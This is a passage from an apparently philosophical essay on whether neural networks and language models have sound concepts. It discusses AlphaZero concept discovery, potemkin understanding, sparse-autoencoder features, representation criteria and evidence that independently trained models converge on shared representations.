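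The distinction between a proxy and a concept is less clear than this makes it seem. Every human concept also fails at some task. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones still partly understands addition. Boge could reply that the child can revise her concept and connect it with others, such as debt or temperature. That is a real difference from SciNet, whose units only help predict a pendulum. But a system could have more or fewer of these connections, so proxies would gradually become concepts as the connections increased. Boge accepts something close to this when he says that crediting networks with concepts may become much more reasonable as they begin to handle several kinds of input.

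Another problem with the argument from smudges is that it relies on our finding the smudges meaningless. Boge's main worry is about networks that use patterns which look meaningless to us but are informative, so he can't also treat looking meaningless as a sign that a network has gone wrong. A better objection is that the smudges made the pictures worse. The network's task was to produce pictures that could pass for photographs, and removing the units that made the smudges improved the pictures.

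Boge's main worry, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, is that a network may predict successfully by using a feature that is really in the data but that no scientist has a concept for. Researchers could interpret SciNet's units easily because physicists already knew which two constants to compare them with. If the same units had come from a system nobody understood, researchers would have had nothing to compare them with. Physicists needed years of experiment and argument to arrive at concepts like spin and entanglement, and Boge doubts they could have just read such concepts off a network. He thinks the problem is worse because the network has only proxies, whereas a system with real concepts might have been able to explain them to us.

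### Teaching chess to grandmasters

People can try to learn the missing concepts from the network. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its internal states nevertheless corresponded to many human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have yet (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

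They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's activations that would separate the two. A direction is a list of weights, v, one for each unit, and the score of a board position is the weighted sum of the units' activity. They made the total size of the weights as small as possible, on condition that

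v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. (Weights of zero would satisfy this trivially, so a useful solution needs some margin between the scores.) Suppose that only three units matter and that their activity is (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 0, 4) in the preferred line, and (1, 1, 5) and then (1, 2, 4) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 2 and 3 against 1 and 1, so the first unit is enough. Keeping the weights small discourages the method from including units that it doesn't need.

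Many of the directions found this way apply to only one position or represent things players already know, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained this early version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

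To test for novelty, they ran AlphaZero's games and games between human grandmasters through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games than during the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The second filter shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters' play, but some grandmasters might still have the concept.

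Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
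| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's move left the opponent's king less safe, so a few moves later AlphaZero could sacrifice its queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's move, the sacrifice would have lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them this way. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

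These results are encouraging but not very firm. Of the 13 concepts tested, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any whole-puzzle changes that fit these counts. Even with the larger error, the gain would be unlikely to be pure chance. But the new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, and think the second is less likely to affect players this experienced. A comparison group who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to rule out the second possibility, as a similar comparison did for the student network.

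### Is a teachable concept a sound one?

People can learn bad concepts too, as students of astrology do with "Scorpio". In the chess study, both the student network and the grandmasters succeeded by choosing the move AlphaZero would have chosen. If AlphaZero had a bad habit, they could have learned it just as well.

AlphaZero plays far better than any person, which makes this less likely, but a strong player can still have some weak ideas. A more direct test would be to have grandmasters play on from these positions against equally strong opponents, making AlphaZero's move in half the games and their own first choice in the other half. If AlphaZero's moves won more often, that would be evidence that the concept was good for chess, even if the grandmasters could not say what it was.

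Teachability is some evidence of soundness. The student network had to find the right move in positions it hadn't been trained on, so a direction that fitted a single position by accident would have failed. This shows that the concept is projectible, at least from some of the positions that illustrate it to others.

A concept that people can't learn may still be sound. Teaching tests whether people can grasp a concept, which the representationalist standard doesn't require. A failed lesson may also only show that the lesson was too short. The grandmasters had only four examples of each concept to study, so the two concepts on which they got worse may be as good as the rest.

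A pragmatist has more reason to care about access, because people must be able to correct mistakes in using a concept. In chess they can do this without understanding the concept, since players who rely on a bad idea soon start losing games. In medicine it can take years to find out that a prediction was wrong. Suppose a network predicts heart disease from scans by using a feature that no doctor understands, and the hospital then buys a new scanner. If doctors understood the feature, they could check whether the new scanner still picked it up. Otherwise they might not discover a problem until patients whom the network had classified as healthy began having heart attacks.

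## Do language models use concepts by the standards of human practice?

We can ask a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, what it means by a term, whereas a doctor can't ask a network that reads scans about its features. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of human writing, and they can usually define a common term well. When a person does that, we take it as evidence that they have the concept. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that this inference may fail for models. Until recently only people could talk fluently about many subjects, so we tend to see a mind behind fluent language, whether or not there is one.

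### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained how an ABAB rhyme scheme works, then produced lines that didn't rhyme. When asked about those lines, it recognised that they didn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were said to be only fronts.

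To see why a short exam works on people, suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways. Some think its lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of the standard 5, 7 and 5, and others count any three-line poem as one. Then we could test someone with a single poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, because only a person with the right concept would say it isn't a haiku.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f* be the correct way of sorting cases, and let F be all the ways in which people might sort them. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

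if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The test can detect only the misunderstandings we thought to check for. A model might have learned to count 5-7-5 poems as haiku unless they mention snow. If the test included no poems about snow, the model would pass despite misunderstanding the concept, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who added 2 correctly until he reached 1000. So an exam designed for people works on a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble people's.

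In the experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task. It had to decide whether something was an instance of the concept, write an instance that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The table shows how often some of the models failed. (Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification figures so that guessing scores 1, and the table undoes this.)

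| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The study's biggest gap is that no people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition probably isn't a keystone for people either. The researchers tried to address this by also requiring some correct classifications before they counted a keystone as passed, and the models then did only slightly better. But their measure here was demanding. If a model must get ten further questions right to count as understanding a concept, one that is right 95% of the time will pass only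 about 60% of the time.

Some of the failures may also have little to do with the concepts. For the biases, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists. The models disagreed with that vote 31% to 41% of the time, but were wrong about only 9% to 27% of the game theory examples. Psychologists can presumably also disagree about whether a post shows "naive cynicism". In the writing tasks, GPT-4o failed 78% of the time on game theory and 18% on biases. The game theory tasks had conditions, such as never using the same number twice in a table of payoffs, that a model could break without misunderstanding the concept.

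Another of their tests avoids the problem of disputed labels. The researchers had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether what it had written was an instance. The two answers conflicted 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, to 32% for GPT-4o.

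A model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. In a further test, models wrote new questions about concepts from exam questions they had answered correctly. They answered the new questions, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and then graded the answers. The grades from o3-mini were wrong 33% of the time, slightly more than the average of 31%. In one case, a version of Claude asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" and then marked the answer wrong.

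### Newer models

These models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the experiment on 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from studies of related gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an item is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable items. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. On the same kind of problem, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Claude Opus 4.8 only 0.08 lower, though both had a large gap on computer code. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the gaps may be smaller in normal use.

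Even the definitions are less reliable than the 94.2% suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with an essential part missing, and the models accepted many of them. One described a backup as an element left inoperative "until a failure occurs", without saying that the failure must be in the main element. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected, apparently because the reasoning models filled in the missing part from prior knowledge. An engineer reading quickly might do the same, so accepting a careless definition isn't always a sign of a bad concept.

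A model may also understand a rule and lose its place while applying it. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that strong models understood the specifications of artificial languages but made mistakes in carrying out the rules step by step, often because they lost track of which step they had reached. We don't say that someone lacks the concept of addition because she drops a digit in a long sum. (The study relied on another language model to diagnose the errors, which makes the finding less secure.)

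*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) presents evidence against the criticism that language models only string words together according to how often they occur together. It tested models on tasks resembling an invented language, and argues that patterns of words occurring together can't explain how well the models followed the language's rules. Models may therefore have some grasp of rules despite their mistakes, but those mistakes show that a model can define a concept well and still use it incorrectly.

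### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Another approach is to look for the concept inside the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined Claude 3 Sonnet. They recorded the activations in one of its middle layers and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild them from a small number of parts:

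x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is the strength of one feature. Training penalises the autoencoder both for rebuilding x badly and for using too much total activity, so only a few features are active at a time. The largest version had about 34 million features. (Whether the method would find the same features again is a separate question.)

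Researchers then look at what makes a feature active. One feature in Claude responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the feature was most active, the input was nearly always about the bridge, but weaker activity indicated the bridge less reliably.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a feature matches a concept. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and specificity, as these researchers use the word, is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppose we test a feature on 500 passages about the bridge and 500 about other things, and it is active in 450 of the passages about the bridge and 50 of the others. Its sensitivity is 450 out of 500, or 90%. Its specificity is also 90%, because 450 of the 500 passages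 in which it is active are about the bridge.

That specificity depends on how we chose the passages. In ordinary text, perhaps 100 passages in a million are about the bridge. The same feature would be active in 90 of them and in about 100,000 others, so its specificity would be below 0.1%. Counting only strong activity would exclude many of the others, but it would probably also miss passages that mention the bridge in passing.

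To test the causal effect of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its highest normal value. When they asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of its usual answer that it was an AI without a body. This shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence about the feature's everyday role, because the feature never reaches that value in normal use. Removing the feature while Claude answers ordinary questions about the bridge would test that role better.

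### When does a feature represent something?

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), gives three criteria for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes similar conditions and measures information by

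I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is our uncertainty about whether z is present, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state R. With our thousand passages, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a passage is about the bridge. Knowing whether the feature is active leaves 0.47 bits, so the feature carries 0.53 bits of information.

Yetman requires a representation's information to play a causal role in behaviour that concerns the thing represented, and that behaviour must survive small changes in circumstances. If carrying information were enough, almost everything would be a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who uses it to find a street. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed, so the map still represents Toronto when someone reads it upside down and reliably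 gets lost.

The bridge feature probably meets Harding's first two criteria. To show misrepresentation, we need a case in which the feature is active, the bridge isn't the subject, and the model makes a mistake as a result. Amplifying the feature seems to provide one, since the model described a bridge when asked about itself. A more natural case would be a photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, another red suspension bridge. If the photograph activated the feature and the model began to describe San Francisco, we could trace the mistake to a state that represented the wrong bridge.

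But the claim that it was the wrong bridge assumes that we know what the feature stands for. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that examples don't settle this. He discusses a network that learned to recognise scenes and developed a unit that was active for aeroplanes, which help in recognising hangars and airfields. He says the unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars rather than to a plane. In the training pictures, the two could cover exactly the same regions.

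Letting the researcher choose the examples helps only partly. In one method Räz describes, the researcher collects pictures that illustrate a concept and random pictures that don't, and finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two sets. If every plane in the first set is shiny, the direction could stand for planes, for shiny tubes, or for something no one has thought of. The examples fix part of the category but not the concept, because different concepts can pick out the same things, as "triangular" and "trilateral" do.

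Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial pictures. We could show the network a wooden plane and a shiny tube on a factory floor. Each test would rule out some possibilities, but no number of tests would rule out all of them. The same is true of people, since no finite number of examples could show which rule Wittgenstein's pupil was following, so the objection doesn't show that networks lack concepts. But it is a reason to test what a model infers as well as what it recognises. Räz counts inferences, such as the step from "cat" to "animal", as part of a concept's meaning, and thinks there is evidence that networks learn some of them. If a network had the concept of a plane, activating the unit should make the network more likely to predict wings or a runway, and not just more shiny metal.

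### Wrong by whose standard?

Someone who accepts Harding's criteria still has to say what makes a state's activity a mistake. If a kitchen thermometer reads 60 °C in boiling water, it is wrong because people made it to show the temperature. Perhaps a language model, too, is wrong only by the standard of the people who use it.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a model's states can have functions of their own. Like Millikan, they explain function by selection. Training changes a model's weights and keeps the changes that improve its output. If a state carried information about the bridge, and training kept the state because that information helped, then its function is to carry that information. If the state is active for a different bridge, such as the one in Lisbon, it has misfired, whether or not anyone notices.

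One difficulty is that training first selects for predicting text, and text contains mistakes. For example, many people have written the false claim that we use only 10% of our brains. When a model predicts "10%" in such a sentence, it may correctly match what the writer put, so its states have done what training selected them for. Mollo and Millière think later training on people's judgements of the model's answers gives a clearer link to the world, because people can judge whether an answer is true.

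In a common version of this stage, people compare two answers, A and B, and engineers fit a score r to each so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

They then adjust the model to give answers with higher scores. If 70 out of 100 people prefer one answer about the brain, it scores about 0.85 higher than the other, and training makes the model more likely to give it, whether it is the correct answer or the myth. The resulting function depends on what people approve of, which is close to the truth only when they know the subject.

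In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that words have meaning because people use them under shared norms, and that training on human feedback brings a model's use under those norms too. He therefore rejects the demand that a model must first connect its symbols to things in the world. But in another 2024 paper, he argues that models currently can't perform speech acts such as promising, because they aren't agents.

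A more recent reply is that models borrow this meaning from people. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models sidestep the problem of connecting symbols to the world rather than solve it. People have already connected the words to things by handling, seeing and arguing about them, and the models exploit the result. On this view, a model's competence depends on human experience and norms, and we shouldn't credit the model with understanding.

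In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's theory to make a stronger objection. An electrician who says that a pipe is copper takes on a commitment that other people can hold her to. If a chatbot says the same and the pipe turns out to be plastic, the plumber who relied on the chatbot has to deal with the leak and explain it to the customer. Fenoglio argues that only people enforce the standards of correctness in such exchanges, that only people are accountable, and that a model's output counts as a reason or evidence only if people treat it that way.

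He thinks better models wouldn't change this. A model may retract a claim when challenged, or report accurately on its own internal states, but he counts this as only behaviour. To make a commitment, it would have to be in a position where others could sanction it and it bore the consequences. He acknowledges that no behavioural test could show that a model is in such a position, but leaves open whether future institutions could put machines in one.

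Fenoglio has a good point about responsibility. If a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, it would be absurd for the hospital to say that the chatbot has accepted the blame. But his criterion has an odd result if we use it to decide who has concepts. Suppose a new law let people sue chatbots, which would pay damages from their own accounts. If that law created the position he describes, chatbots could come to have concepts overnight without any change in what they could do. This makes sense for a status like being prime minister, which depends on how others treat someone, but less sense for the ability to tell copper from plastic.

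The two sides also agree on more than they first appear to. Something can be subject to a norm without holding itself or others to it, as when a chess program makes an illegal move. Mollo and Millière's explanation of error requires only that the model be subject to a norm. In their account, the standard comes from people, who wrote the text and rated the answers, but after training we can't make a misfiring state correct just by deciding that it is. Much the same is true of a child who learned the word "copper" from her parents.

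### Inheriting a practice

Where a model got its concepts matters more for judging their soundness than whether it can be held accountable for how it uses them. If it learned them from human usage, we should expect it to have learned bad concepts along with good ones. The text from which it learned "temperature" and "tree nut" also contains the astrological concept "Scorpio". A model trained only on British newspapers from 1915 would have learned to predict cruelty from Germans.

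Floridi and colleagues' definition of success makes this dependence explicit. For a person in situation h, they compare the claims that the model's answer supports with the claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable human sources. The model avoids what they call hallucination if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that all of its claims are also among the human ones. They point out that a claim can pass this test and still be false. A model trained on the chemistry books of 1760 would pass if it wrote that burning metal releases phlogiston. If it wrote that the metal takes in part of the air, it would fail, despite being right, because the sources didn't support the claim. The test measures how faithfully a model follows a practice, and says nothing about how good the practice is.

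Human feedback can correct some inherited faults, but it may change only the words a model uses. Raters might teach the 1915 model never to write "Boche" while it still inferred cruelty from nationality. To check for that inference, we could give the model two letters of reference, identical except that one is for a German and the other for a Dane, and ask which applicant it would trust with children. Brandom recommends the same test for people, in which we state the inference and ask whether anyone can defend it.

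A model's concept can also be worse than the human concepts it copies. The potemkin results suggest that a model can learn a good definition without learning to apply it. A model may also mix practices that people keep apart. A cook can call a coconut a nut and an allergist can warn patients about tree nuts, and each concept works well for its own purpose. A model trained on text from both might make a mistake that neither of them would, using the cook's grounds for the word but drawing the allergist's conclusion, and so warn a patient about coconut because it has "nut" in its name.

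People also correct their concepts from experience. The villagers who mistake a poisonous mushroom for an edible one will eventually notice that those who eat it fall ill. A model trained on their recipes learns only what they wrote down. If the villagers discover their mistake after the model is trained, it may keep recommending the mushroom until someone retrains it or gives it the new information.

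## Is agreement between independently trained models evidence that their concepts are real?

If two language models both say a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, they may have learned the mistake from the same texts. Agreement is stronger evidence when the learners had less in common. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in the mountains of New Guinea in the 1920s, recalled that the local hunters had 136 names for the 137 species he distinguished, using one name for two similar warblers. The hunters had no museum specimens and no theory of evolution, so the natural explanation is that the forest contained about 137 kinds of bird, and that Mayr and the hunters had each noticed them.

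Similarly, if networks with different designs and training data sort things in the same way, the categories may exist in the world. But this is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well we can rule out other explanations.

### Other reasons to agree

Mayr and the hunters saw the same birds with the same kind of eyes. Both wanted to tell the birds apart, and both presumably preferred a few clear groups to many intricate ones. Networks can likewise share data, architecture (how their units connect), training aims and a bias towards simple solutions. Any of these could make them agree on a category that isn't a natural kind.

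Two networks that learn about shoes from the same shop's photographs may both respond to the grey background. Data from separate sources can share a bias too. People photograph and write about weddings more often than visits to the dentist, so a network trained on pictures and another trained on text will both learn a biased representation of human life. Networks can also share mistakes, since an image made to fool one often fools others.

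Shared aims can have a similar effect. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study networks that learn about coloured shapes. In such a network, one direction in the activations leads from circles to squares among red things, and another does so among blue things. If the two directions are parallel, their similarity α is 1 and the network encodes shape in the same way for both colours. For a simple kind of network, they prove that after long training

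α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ measures how much the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, compared with shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the targets, the answers the network should give. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If the targets treat shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, however tangled the inputs are. Two networks could therefore end up with the same tidy concept of shape because the person who wrote the targets already had it. (In one common type of more realistic network, the targets matter less and the inputs more.)

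A bias towards simplicity is harder to rule out, because all the networks may have it. Two systems can behave alike without being alike inside. For example, a machine needs only two internal states to print 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, but a machine with four states can print the same thing. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, proves that some simple behaviours have implementations so different that one can't be mapped onto the other, even roughly. But for two special classes of machine, under certain conditions, the smallest machines that behave almost identically have almost the same structure. So if training favours small solutions, networks that behave alike may also become alike inside.

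Agreement between two networks is stronger evidence that a category is real when they would be less likely to agree on an artefact. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a category is real, and we expect the networks to agree on a real category 90% of the time. If they have so much in common that they would also agree on an artefact 80% of the time, their agreement raises the probability that the category is real only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If they would agree on an artefact only 10% of the time, it raises the probability to 90%.

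### Pictures and captions

The best-known claim of this kind is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different aims, data and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Plato compared the things we see to shadows on the wall of a cave. On this hypothesis, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and a good enough network could infer the event from either.

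To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. They then found the ten pictures nearest to each picture and the ten captions nearest to its caption, and counted how many items were on both lists:

score = average over all items i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

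A(i) and B(i) are the two lists of neighbours, and k is their length. For a photograph of a ginger cat on a red sofa, with k = 3, the vision model's list might be a second ginger cat, a red armchair and a dog on a red sofa, while the language model's might be that second ginger cat, a grey cat and a kitten. The lists share one item out of three, so this photograph scores 0.33.

More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 in a set of 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement plus noise. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than the weak ones did.

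"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one. And deep networks favour simple fits to their data, perhaps more strongly as they grow. The third reason is also one of the rival explanations for agreement between models, because the simplest pattern that fits the data needn't be a real division in the world.

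Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be certain. Some networks learn by telling things that occur together from things that don't. With enough data, such a network comes to measure the similarity of a and b by

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant. If forks and knives are each in 10% of scenes, and 5% of scenes contain both, this is log(0.05 / 0.01) = log 5, or about 1.6. The number is the same whether the network sees forks in photographs or reads about them, provided that each photograph and each description captures the scene completely. They found some support for this in colours. Colours that often occur together in pictures, and colour words that language models treat as similar, gave roughly the same arrangement as human colour perception.

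Real captions leave a lot out. Huh and colleagues accept that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that it isn't clear what a "statistical model of reality" is, and argues that if the model is inside the network, we must either credit the network with knowledge or admit to using a metaphor. The formula gives one definite answer, but a record of which things occur together isn't a list of natural kinds, since forks, for example, occur with knives because of how people lay tables.

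### How well the scores hold up

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. On some measures, those that compare all the distances between items at once, the score expected from unrelated networks rises with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs, so their best match tends to be higher by chance, just as the best of fifty dice rolls is usually higher than the best of two.

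Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and to repeat the whole analysis many times. Let τ be a score that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that would be negative. An observed score of 0.46 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.40, the corrected score is only 0.10. After this correction, the link between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models weakened, with the correlation falling from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which things are near each other, but not about how far apart they are.

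Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even shared nearest neighbours are much evidence of agreement between vision and language models. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest item to a car may be the same for both models simply because there is only one other car. Among millions, the nearest item can differ, with the vision model matching a car in the same pose and the language model matching a caption that mentions the same make. When they increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, the vision-language score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more. Longer captions raised the vision-language score, but the gains had stopped by 250 words.

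An item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so the test on the larger collection is far stricter. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this explains at least part of the fall in the score. The score stays stable if the number of neighbours stays at 1% of the collection. They also argue that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction, so they still consider overall convergence an open question.

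The stricter test matters for whether two models have the same representation, but perhaps less for whether they share a concept. Two people can both have the concept of a car even if one thinks of cars by shape and the other by make. Koepke and colleagues took labelled photographs of many kinds of thing, averaged the pictures within each class, and compared how the models arranged the classes. The agreement between vision and language models was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. This is fairly good evidence that the models share broad categories. But people had chosen the classes beforehand, so we can't conclude that the networks would have drawn those boundaries themselves.

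The captions also affect the result. Koepke and colleagues found that, among recent language models, agreement with vision models no longer rose with scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found the trend again among newer models when they used clean, detailed captions. The correlation between a model's score on a broad knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with these captions and 0.46 with the original ones from Wikipedia. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics.

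Herbst and colleagues measured agreement scores above 0.3 between vision and language models when the captions were good, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same type. They used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their results don't answer the objection about larger collections. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that agreement depends partly on the test data, because a representation depends on both the model and its input.

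A more demanding test is to translate between two networks without matched examples, using only the arrangement of points in each. If the arrangements were the same, researchers could lay one over the other like two maps of a coastline. They have managed such translation in some cases, and *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looks for a shared arrangement in recordings of human brain activity. Koepke and colleagues reply that the successes with pictures and text come from restricted datasets and don't carry over to realistic ones.

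### Natural latents

These studies measure agreement without explaining which concepts learners should agree on. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed an answer in 2021, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. A cyclist, for example, needs to know the pressure in a tyre but not the position of each air molecule. Wentworth hypothesises that the few details that do matter at a distance are roughly the ones people have concepts for, and that a wide variety of other learners would pick them out too.

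Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's concept must be available to another. A latent variable is something a learner uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Λ accounts for all the dependence between the parts, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
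- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out Λ, so the uncertainties H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, or nearly so.

Temperature is their standard example. Two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same observations, which have two parts, X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that also accounts for the dependence between the parts. This is because anything Alice can recover from each part separately is information the parts share, and all the information they share passes through Bob's latent. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of X₁ or the whole of X₂ as his latent, so Alice's must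 be recoverable from each. The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

A coin of unknown bias shows what the errors are like. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two runs are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately. If p is the chance of heads, the share of heads in one run has a standard deviation of

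√(p(1 − p) / 1,000)

which is 0.016 for a fair coin and smaller for any other. The first run might give 612 heads and the second 598, and either would let us estimate the bias fairly well, but neither fixes it exactly.

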